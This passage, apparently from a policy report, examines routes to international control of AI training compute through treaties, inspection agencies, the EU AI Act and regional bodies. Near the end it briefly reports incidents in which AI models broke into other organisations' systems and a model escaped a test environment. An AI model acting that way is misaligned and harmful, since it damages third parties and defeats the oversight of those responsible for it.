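The sponsors could then add to the original draft. One new paragraph might create a voluntary chip registry under Article 22, with a small staff to compare exporters' and importers' reports. Another might request the Court's opinion on what duties states already have to prevent harm from AI systems trained on their territory. The sponsors might also promise developing countries access to computing power for approved uses. This would cost the richer sponsors money, but they would struggle to find ninety votes without something like it.

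Members can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph, as they did on the 1951 resolution on Korea. The paragraph on exports would almost certainly get one. China would call it an attempt to hold back other countries' development, and many of the governments that voted for the Russian draft would be inclined to agree. If that paragraph failed and the rest passed, the Assembly would have recommended licensing in every country but left decisions about chip sales to the states that make the chips.

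## A treaty and an inspection agency outside the Security Council

Any inspectors the General Assembly sent to a data centre would need the host government's consent, which governments usually give by treaty. By ratifying one, a state can accept limits on training runs, open its sites to foreign inspectors and promise to obey later decisions by the treaty's members, even those it votes against. It does not need the Security Council's permission to do this. The members write their own voting rules and need not give anyone a veto.

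Supporters can also point out that nearly every country has already accepted international inspection of a sensitive industry. More than 180 states have agreements that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit chemical plants, has 193 member states, including the Council's five permanent members.

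The weakness of the treaty route also comes from consent, because a government that stays out has no duties under the treaty.

### How a treaty gets past a blocked forum

Disarmament talks often run by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others support. The others can then take the text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly can adopt the text and open it for signature, but the treaty binds only the governments that choose to join. The Assembly can also call a conference to write a treaty, and it can set the conference's voting rule. Supporters of three arms treaties have used the Assembly in these ways.

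| Treaty | Vote on the text (for, against, abstaining) | Condition for entry into force | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 158, 3, 5 | Ratification by 44 named states; not yet met | United States and China have signed but not ratified; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023; India has not signed |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | 154, 3, 23 | 50 ratifications; in force since 2014 | United States, Russia, India |
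| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 122, 1, 1 | 50 ratifications; in force since 2021 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva spent more than two years negotiating the test ban. In August 1996 India blocked consensus on the finished text. It objected that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by any date and could not enter into force unless India ratified it. Australia took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September.

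The clause India disliked has kept the treaty out of force for thirty years. It requires ratification by all 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the Geneva talks, and nine ratifications are still missing. Britain, Russia and China had insisted on the clause because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test. The sponsors had got around India's veto in Geneva, but the clause gave India and each of the other 43 states a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

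The treaty has still had some effect. Its signatories set up a commission in Vienna that runs a worldwide network of seismic, sound and radiation sensors, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. In the 25 years after 1998, only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device. But the commission can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force.

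The United States made consensus a condition of joining the talks on the Arms Trade Treaty. At the final conference, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. Kenya and other supporters sent it to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later. Because the treaty needed ratification by only fifty states, and any fifty would do, it was in force by the end of 2014. It forbids arms sales that a government knows would be used for genocide or attacks on civilians, and requires exporters to assess other risks. The United States signed it in 2013 and renounced its signature in 2019. China, which had abstained, joined in 2020, so a major power that stays out at first may still join later. The treaty has no inspectors, and many members do not file the yearly reports it requires.

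The sponsors of the nuclear ban treaty avoided a consensus rule from the beginning. The General Assembly called a conference that could decide by a two-thirds vote, and the conference finished the text within four months. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away. More than seventy states have joined. Supporters say the treaty has made nuclear weapons less acceptable, but no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it.

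If treaty negotiations run by consensus, the major powers take part but can weaken or block the text, whereas majority voting gives them less reason to attend. For a compute treaty, their absence is probably the worse problem, because a ban on large training runs would do little if it covered only countries where nobody conducts them.

A sponsor might tie the treaty's entry into force to a share of the world's compute. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, needed ratification by industrialised states with 55 per cent of that group's emissions. After the United States refused to join, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia, and it did not enter into force until 2005. A 55 per cent rule for AI compute would give the United States a veto, since most of that compute is on its territory. It is safer to require a low number of ratifications without naming states that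 must ratify.

### The autonomous weapons talks in November 2026

Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the latest test of a forum that decides by consensus, ended in Geneva on 21 November. The convention restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, and its 128 parties have spent more than a decade discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human approval. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations.

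The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The parties settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains. Some formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

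The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. She has a point, because the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), and 163 states had supported negotiations in an Assembly committee. Supporters could take a text to the Assembly, as Kenya did, and some observers already want a process outside the convention.

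A compute treaty is much further behind, because no forum is negotiating one and its supporters have no agreed elements to take to another forum. If they began in a body that works by consensus, the same two powers would probably object.

### How the IAEA and OPCW decide and inspect

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a 35-member Board of Governors that takes most decisions by a simple majority of those voting. The countries most advanced in nuclear technology are assured of seats, and the rest are elected. The major nuclear states therefore nearly always sit on the board, but none can block a decision alone. An AI agency could use the same arrangement to give the United States and China permanent seats without a veto.

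Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspection. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts against what they find, take samples, and leave cameras and seals in place between visits. Many states have also accepted a protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared locations at short notice.

The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers do not have to accept IAEA inspections, although each has offered some sites voluntarily. The IAEA is therefore an awkward model for frontier AI, because its inspectors mainly check that states without nuclear weapons do not acquire them, while an AI agency would have to inspect the countries that already lead in AI.

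The OPCW is closer to what is needed, because the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to all its members. Its inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared stocks. The annual conference of all members tries to reach consensus, but can decide questions of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council decides such questions by a two-thirds majority of all its members. A permanent member of the Security Council can lose its seat on the Executive Council, as Russia did in the November 2023 election.

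Any member of the convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 members, vote against it within twelve hours. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs 30 of 51 votes in favour. The chemical weapons rule makes inspections harder to block, but no member has ever used it. Governments may fear that an inspection that finds nothing would clear the suspected state, or that they would be inspected next. A 1998 US law also allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

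### The 2018 vote on chemical attacks in Syria

In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team found the Syrian government responsible for several attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that autumn. The OPCW could still investigate whether someone had used chemical weapons, but nobody had the task of identifying the attackers.

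Britain and its allies then called a special session of the OPCW's members. On 27 June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The proposal needed 71 votes. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame. The majority replied that the convention makes the members responsible for ensuring that states comply with it. Five months later Russia voted against the budget for the new investigators and lost 99 to 27.

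The investigators published their first findings in April 2020 and attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. The Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote and hold office in the organisation. In November 2023 they recommended that governments stop certain chemicals and equipment from reaching Syria.

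The OPCW, a treaty body, had thus taken over a task that a veto had ended in the Security Council. This is the most encouraging precedent for compute, because a treaty body could also take over if a permanent member vetoed an inspection mandate. But the majority could act against Syria only because Syria had already joined the OPCW. The penalties did not make the Assad government cooperate fully. Inspectors began to get real help from Syria only after that government fell in December 2024.

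### Where the chain ends

Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can use force or order sanctions that bind all states. When a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board first asks it to fix the breach, and reports the breach to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The OPCW's members can bring especially serious cases to the same two UN bodies. Only the Security Council can order a compulsory embargo, and any permanent member can veto it.

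In June 2011 the IAEA's Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council for secretly building a reactor. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China again opposed. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States followed with strikes, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. A state can also leave the treaty, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003.

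An agency still has some powers of its own. It can publish what its inspectors found, which gives other governments shared facts that are harder to dismiss than one country's intelligence. It can take away voting rights, stop technical help and, in the IAEA's case, ask for the return of equipment it supplied. These penalties are mild for a state that wants little from the agency, but they would be much heavier if members also had to stop selling the offender something it needed.

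### Proposals for an AI agency

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) bases a plan on this kind of dependence and describes four institutions that states could create in stages.

The first foundation is national regulation. Developers would notify their government before a large training run, and later submit a risk assessment and obtain approval. Large data centres would report how their chips were used, and auditors would check the reports. The United States had adopted some reporting requirements by executive order when Belfield wrote, but it revoked the order in January 2025 (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The American part of this foundation is therefore weaker than Belfield assumed.

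The second, an International AI Agency, would both police and promote the technology, as the IAEA does. It would set common safety standards, monitor whether companies and governments followed them, and spread the benefits of AI through training and access to computing power. Monitoring would start with published documents and move on to remote checks of chips and, eventually, visits to the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield does not set a voting rule. He thinks the members would most likely be the United States and its allies, without China, because of mutual hostility, American export controls and fear of espionage.

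The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would impose the penalty. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes the idea from the NPT, which forbids members to supply nuclear material to non-nuclear states unless it is under IAEA safeguards. A registry would track each chip from factory to destruction, and could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. Later chips might be located by timing their response to a signal, or be designed to stop working unless a permit is regularly renewed. A state that lost access could regain it by complying again.

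Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together in secure facilities. Inspectors would then have fewer projects to watch, but the partnership would itself be a developer. Countries outside it would reasonably wonder whether its members would judge their own project as strictly as anyone else's.

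Belfield responds to the common objection that AI is software, and so nothing like uranium, by arguing that training depends on physical compute. He admits that the plan would become much less attractive if developers no longer needed ever more compute, or could spread training over many sites. He also accepts that his institutions could take years or decades to set up. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s, well over a decade after the agency's founding. Ansari found that the chip-level tools a treaty would need most are also the least developed.

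In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation, which Belfield treats as the closest alternative to his own proposal. It would certify jurisdictions and leave each government to supervise companies. Its auditors would check whether a country had adequate laws and a regulator that enforced them. Any state could seek certification, and the scheme would cover only civilian AI. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export chips to them.

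The proposal borrows from bodies that set international rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote of its 36-member council, and a standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states object. It also audits national regulators. Individual governments impose the penalties. In 2021 the US aviation authority found that Mexico's regulator did not meet international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until 2023. In shipping, port officials can detain a foreign vessel that fails an inspection.

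The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has no founding treaty and about forty members, but it and its regional partners assess the laws of some two hundred jurisdictions. When it lists a jurisdiction as deficient, banks elsewhere treat customers there as riskier, and many governments change their laws to get off the list. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the banks' response would be a cloud company or chip maker refusing customers from a listed country.

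But the task force would be a poor model for the agency's voting and membership rules. It decides by consensus, and its members have not agreed to Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia. Most of the jurisdictions it judges also have no seat of their own at the meetings where its members set the standards.

Governments would accept certification more easily than foreign inspectors inside a data centre, and a small agency could do it. But certification depends on an honest national regulator, which is a serious weakness where the government itself is the suspect. A state could pass every audit of its civilian rules and still train a powerful system in a military facility. Belfield sees certification and inspection as points on a spectrum, so an agency might begin with certification and add inspections of the few dozen largest sites.

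### China's new organisation

China has already founded an intergovernmental body for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement establishing the Shanghai-based organization, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed soon after. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Malaysia and Iran among the signatories. No G7 or EU country signed at the launch, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

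By November the number had reached 38, and China had become the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The Russian site Klerk gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, but links it to Russia's acceptance, so the date may apply only to Russia. The organisation has held its first summit, in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

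WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as building skills and access in developing countries, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work on AI. SESEC mentions no inspections, limits on training or penalties, and does not say how the Council votes. At the summit, an Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and criticised restrictions on technology. Many other members probably joined for similar reasons and would not welcome an agency that withheld chips.

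WAICO could still matter for a compute treaty. Any state can join, and China's ambassador in Washington has publicly invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China could offer WAICO's members a place in a wider agreement, or present the organisation as a reason not to have one. But apart from China, no member makes leading AI chips, so WAICO could not enforce a rule like Belfield's.

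### Why would the states with the compute join?

The main objection to all these designs is that the most important governments can decline to join. The nuclear ban treaty has more than seventy parties, but none of them has nuclear weapons. A compute treaty without the United States and China could likewise have a hundred members and an excellent voting rule but almost no frontier training runs to license.

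Belfield replies that states will join to get chips. Advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't simply buy a large stock and then leave. A few allied countries control the supply, so they could start the scheme without waiting for universal agreement. Earlier treaties have also made trade conditional on membership. The Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its members since 2000 from trading a whole class of listed chemicals with countries outside it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, banned trade in them with non-members, and every UN member has now joined.

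Making chip sales conditional on inspection works best on countries that want many advanced chips and cannot make them. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which might resent the condition but would have a strong reason to meet it. He also argues that China, which American export controls already cut off from the best chips, would at least gain a way to have the restrictions lifted. That is an incentive only if Chinese leaders believe Washington would sell to them after a good inspection report, and they have little reason to believe that now.

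The reply is weak against the United States, because the other suppliers of chips and chipmaking tools would have to cut off their most important ally. Even a smaller power can sometimes get the condition waived. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of states that export nuclear goods, allowed its members to sell those goods to India, although India has never joined the NPT. India was a large market, and the United States wanted it as a partner.

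Conditional access could therefore bring most importing countries into a treaty, and might one day bring in China. It could not compel the United States, which would join only if it feared dangerous systems itself or if China agreed to the same limits in return.

### The licensing draft as a treaty

Suppose the sponsors of the vetoed draft turn it into a treaty. They would not need the first paragraph's finding under Article 39, and could state their concern about untested systems in the preamble. The second paragraph, on licences for training runs above 10^26 operations, would bind every state that ratified the treaty. Each government would issue its own licences, and the agency would certify the national licensing authorities and inspect the largest data centres.

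The treaty should put the 10^26 threshold in an annex that members can change by a two-thirds vote. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits this way, and the change binds even those who voted against it. If every new threshold required ratification, it would be out of date before it took effect.

The third paragraph would become a rule that members may export advanced chips only to data centres in certified jurisdictions. As with an Assembly recommendation, an exporter that followed the rule could still breach a trade agreement with a country outside the treaty.

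If inspectors found that a company in a member state had trained a model with three times the permitted compute and no licence, the agency could publish the finding and give the government ninety days to act. If the government did nothing, a two-thirds vote could suspend the state's voting rights and certificate, and the other members would then have to stop shipping chips to it. The state could not veto any of these steps, and it would still lose the chips if it left the treaty. If the members also wanted a worldwide embargo, they would have to ask the Security Council, where the original draft failed.

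The treaty might enter into force after thirty ratifications, including those of the main chip-exporting states that were willing to join. If the United States or China stayed outside, the agency could not inspect that country's data centres, and members would have to decide whether to apply the export rule to it.

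## Regional organisations, with the European Union as the main case

Regional organisations already have members, budgets and sometimes courts, whereas a new treaty agency would have to recruit members one by one and might never gain the governments that matter most. The European Union can pass laws that bind all 27 member states, including those that voted against them, and it can fine companies directly, which the Security Council cannot do. It needs no Security Council approval for either. After a veto, a regional body could therefore start work on governing compute while other governments were still arguing about where to negotiate.

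### What the Charter allows

When governments met in 1945 to finish the UN Charter, Latin American states had been building a regional system since the late nineteenth century. They feared that a veto in the new Security Council would stop them from handling conflicts in their own region. Other governments wanted the Council in charge everywhere, and Chapter VIII of the Charter is a rather ambiguous compromise.

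Article 52 of the UN Charter lets regional bodies deal with matters of peace and security that are "appropriate for regional action", provided they respect the UN's purposes and principles (United Nations, *Chapter VIII*). Under Article 53, however, "no enforcement action shall be taken" by regional bodies without the Security Council's authorisation, except against the enemy states of the Second World War (Brohmer and Ress, 2002, *Article 53*).

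The Charter does not define "enforcement action". If the term covers only armed force, a regional body can organise a chip embargo on its own authority. If it also covers the economic measures the Council can order under Article 41, the embargo needs the Council's approval, which a permanent member can veto.

### Sanctions on the Dominican Republic and Cuba

This dispute reached the Council in 1960. That June, agents of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo tried to kill Venezuela's president with a car bomb. On 20 August the Organization of American States (OAS) told its members to break diplomatic relations with the Dominican Republic and stop selling it arms. The Soviet Union then asked the Council to approve the OAS decision, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Meets on OAS Action Relating to Dominican Republic* (1960).

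Time magazine called the Soviet request a time bomb, although it looked helpful. If the Council approved the sanctions under Article 53, it would set a precedent for UN intervention in the OAS and in alliances such as NATO. The Soviet Union could then veto the next OAS sanctions, which might well be against Cuba.

The United States, Argentina and Ecuador proposed that the Council simply take note of the sanctions. They argued that any state may break off relations or trade with another, so several states may agree to do it together. Britain's delegate suggested that enforcement action means only measures that would be unlawful without a Council decision. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 156 (1960)* records that the Council took note by nine votes to none, with two abstentions. It had neither approved the sanctions nor declared approval unnecessary, so both sides kept their legal positions.

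In January 1962 the OAS excluded Cuba's government and suspended arms sales to it. Cuba wanted the Council to ask the International Court of Justice whether Article 53 applied, but the Council refused. That October, after the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba, the OAS recommended that its members use any means, including armed force, to keep further military supplies from the island. The US Navy began stopping ships. American government lawyers argued that this was not enforcement action, because the OAS had recommended it rather than ordered it. They also argued that the Council had approved it by not objecting. The second argument is especially weak, since a permanent member could veto an objection and then treat the Council's silence as consent.

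Later practice has mostly followed the American view of economic measures. The EU, the Arab League and the West African economic community have all imposed sanctions without asking the Council. Russia and China dispute the legality of such sanctions, which also depends on rules outside Chapter VIII. Even so, Article 53 probably does not prevent a regional chip embargo. Boarding a ship to seize chips would be much harder to defend.

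The Cuban case also shows that a regional embargo can do little against a country with another supplier. In 1964 the OAS ordered its members to stop nearly all trade with Cuba. Mexico refused, and the Soviet Union, which was not a member, kept supplying the island.

### Liberia and the African Union's right to intervene

Regional bodies have also used force first and received the Council's support afterwards. In August 1990 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent several thousand troops into Liberia's civil war without Council authorisation. Liberia's president, who by then controlled little of the capital, had asked for help. In January 1991 the Council's president commended the West African effort in a statement. In November 1992 the Council praised the effort again in a resolution and imposed an arms embargo on Liberia, and in 1993 the Council sent UN observers to work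 beside the regional force.

Lawyers disagree about whether this later praise made the operation lawful from the beginning. For compute, the politics matter more than the law. No permanent member had much reason to protect any side in Liberia, so none used its veto. If an operation targeted a data centre in the United States or China, the host country would use its veto and resist with armed force.

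The African Union went further. Article 4(h) of its founding act, adopted in 2000, gives it the right to intervene in a member state, if the heads of state so decide, in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. Each member consented to this when it joined. In 2005 the African Union accepted that the Security Council should approve any use of force, but added that in urgent cases approval could come afterwards.

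The African Union has never used Article 4(h) of its Constitutive Act, which lets it intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council authorised 5,000 troops for Burundi, where the government was killing opponents. Burundi's president promised to fight them, and the African Union's heads of state dropped the plan a month later. Article 4(h) does not cover unlicensed training runs, but a regional treaty on compute could similarly have members agree in advance to inspections they might later want to refuse. Burundi shows that the other members might still hesitate to insist on those inspections.

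### The EU's compute rule

The EU's AI Act raises no problem under Article 53 of the UN Charter, because it regulates companies in a market and does not coerce a state. Its main legal basis is Article 114 of one of the EU's founding treaties, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for its single market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, rests on the same article. Such laws need a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so no single government can veto them.

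The Act already contains a FLOP threshold. A general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total (European Commission, *Article 51*). That is a tenth of the limit in the licensing draft. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold because of what it can do or how widely people use it. It must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and can do so without a new law. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that only a handful of companies were making such models at the time.

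The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can arise before a training run has finished. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it has classified.

Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They must also protect the models and the hardware they run on against intrusion. But the Act neither requires a licence to start training nor caps the size of a training run.

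### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and Article 92 of the AI Act lets it request access to the model, including the source code. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model from the market. It can also make a developer's promises legally binding.

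Refusing any of these requests can lead to a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €40 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The company has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

No international AI agency has powers like these. But the Commission's powers over models concern documents and the models themselves, and these articles don't let officials enter a data centre to count the chips. In July the EU gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, the power to carry out inspections, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That power applies to its supervision of certain AI systems, such as those built on general-purpose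 models.

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In some requests, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than thirty companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

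The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter from three civil society groups, which complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the figures for compute.

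In July the AI Office was adding 38 staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). These hires would be enough to examine a few leading developers, but probably not to audit large training runs worldwide.

The Commission also has to consider how Washington might react. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Europe depends heavily on American software, so removing a leading American model from the market would also hurt the European firms that use it. The Commission can withdraw a model, but it will probably do so only after almost everything else has failed.

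### Where the AI Act stops

The incidents exposed a gap in the Act. Most of its duties apply only if a company places a model on the EU market, and the European Commission says the Act does not cover research and development before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment.

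If the model is already on sale in Europe, the Commission has a reasonable case, because the developer must manage the model's risks and report serious incidents. The case is harder to make for an unreleased model. A recital in the Act's introductory text suggests that even a model used only inside a company can count as being on the market if the company needs it to serve customers. A developer could reply that a model it uses only to design its successor serves no customer yet. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about the training run itself, because the most capable systems may be used inside a laboratory for months before they go on sale.

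The Act also excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as worded in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Because of the word "exclusively", a general-purpose model that a company sells to both banks and armies would stay within the Act, but a system built only for a defence ministry would not, however much compute it took. An analysis on the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice.

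The Act applies to companies outside Europe only if they offer their models in the EU. Under the Act, a company in Texas or Shenzhen that doesn't do so may use as much compute as it likes. Most large developers will not want to give up a market of 450 million people, but they can hold back a particular product. In 2024, Meta kept a new version of its Llama model out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

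### Export licences and sanctions

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation controls the export of items with both civilian and military uses. A company needs a licence to send a listed item out of the EU. In September 2025 the Commission added some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to the list. Most listed goods move freely between member states, so a chip sold from Germany to a data centre in Spain needs no licence.

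The EU keeps the common list of controlled items, but national authorities decide on each application. Before approving a sale that another member state has recently refused, an authority must consult that state, but it may then approve the sale anyway. The Commission therefore cannot stop a shipment of chips to an unapproved data centre that a national authority is determined to allow. Governments can also control items that are not on the common list, as the Netherlands has done with some of ASML's machines.

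Sanctions can be stricter, and the EU can impose its own, called autonomous sanctions, without a Security Council resolution. Since February 2022 it has banned the sale of chips and many other technologies to Russia. National authorities can license banned sales only where the ban allows exceptions. The ban applies to everyone in the EU and to European companies and citizens abroad, but not to foreign companies doing business outside the EU. Russia has continued to obtain Western chips through traders in third countries, so the EU now requires exporters of certain goods to prohibit resale to Russia in their sales contracts.

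EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 member governments, so a single veto can block them too. Most of the economic sanctions on Russia must also be renewed every six months, and Hungary repeatedly used the deadlines to win concessions. In December 2025 the other governments avoided this problem for the Russian central bank's assets by freezing them indefinitely under an emergency clause on economic difficulties, which requires only a qualified majority. A chip embargo would not easily fit the same clause.

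European export controls are strong for chipmaking equipment, where they can stop a lithography machine from leaving the Netherlands or a laser from leaving Germany. They are nearly irrelevant to sales of finished chips, such as Nvidia shipping processors made in Taiwan to a customer in the Gulf.

### Other regional bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, is separate from the EU and has its own AI treaty. The treaty requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), including the United States, Canada and Japan. The EU ratified it in May 2026.

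The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. In mid-2026 the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an official treaty record, showed the EU's ratification but no date of entry into force, so the convention was probably not yet binding. Even in force, it would add little to compute control, because it contains no FLOP threshold or inspection system and lets governments exclude national security. It is more useful as evidence that a regional body can write a treaty open to countries outside its region.

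The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy recommends investment in skills, data and computing power but does not bind member states. The union's treaties can take years to enter into force, and its convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in 2014, did not do so until 2023. Africa has a very small share of the world's data centres, so African governments have more reason to seek access to compute than to restrict it.

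The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) matters more to the chip trade, because Malaysia and Singapore have large data centres and many chips pass through them. ASEAN decides by consensus, and its 2024 guide on AI governance is voluntary. Its members have acted separately, as Malaysia did in July 2025 when it began to require permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. A shared register of such permits would make smuggling harder, and ASEAN could create one without becoming like the EU.

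### Strong members and outsiders without a vote

Critics point out that regional bodies often serve their most powerful member. The United States pressed the OAS to isolate Cuba, and Nigeria supplied most of the soldiers and money for the force in Liberia, which Burkina Faso openly opposed. If a regional body controlled compute, its largest member might use safety as a reason to hold back a neighbour's companies.

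The EU is better protected than other regional organisations against obstruction by its most powerful members. Blocking a law usually takes at least four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the population, so even France, Germany and Italy together need a fourth. In November 2023 those three asked the EU to rely on codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most general AI models. France and Germany both had young AI companies to protect. The final AI Act kept binding duties and the 10^25 FLOP threshold for training compute. Large members can still weaken a law during negotiations, but a small state or a company can challenge the final version in the Court of Justice.

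The other common complaint is that the EU exports its rules to countries with no vote on them. A developer that changes a model to meet EU rules will often sell the same version everywhere, so EU officials shape what people in Kenya or Brazil can use. In defence of the EU, every country sets conditions for products sold on its territory, and a foreign company can choose not to sell there. If European tests make a model safer, other countries also benefit for free.

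That defence works for rules on European sales, but not for a ban on shipping chipmaking machines or processors to another country. A country that loses access to them is harmed by a decision made entirely by outsiders, and it can't avoid the harm by staying out of the European market. The Commission seems to accept that European rules are not enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, is pursuing wider rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

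### The licensing draft in the EU

The EU could put much of the vetoed draft's licensing rule into its own law. It already receives notice of training runs well below 10^26 operations. An amendment to the AI Act could require a licence for any run in the EU above 10^26 operations. The EU could also bar a model trained elsewhere from its market unless the developer had passed an equivalent safety check before training.

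The amendment would have to be a genuine market rule. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down an EU ban on tobacco advertising because the power to harmonise the single market is not a general power to regulate. The sponsors could plausibly argue that 27 different national licences would divide the market for AI. Member states would insist on keeping their military projects out. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, but the EU passed the July 2026 amendment in about eight months, so it can move faster when governments agree.

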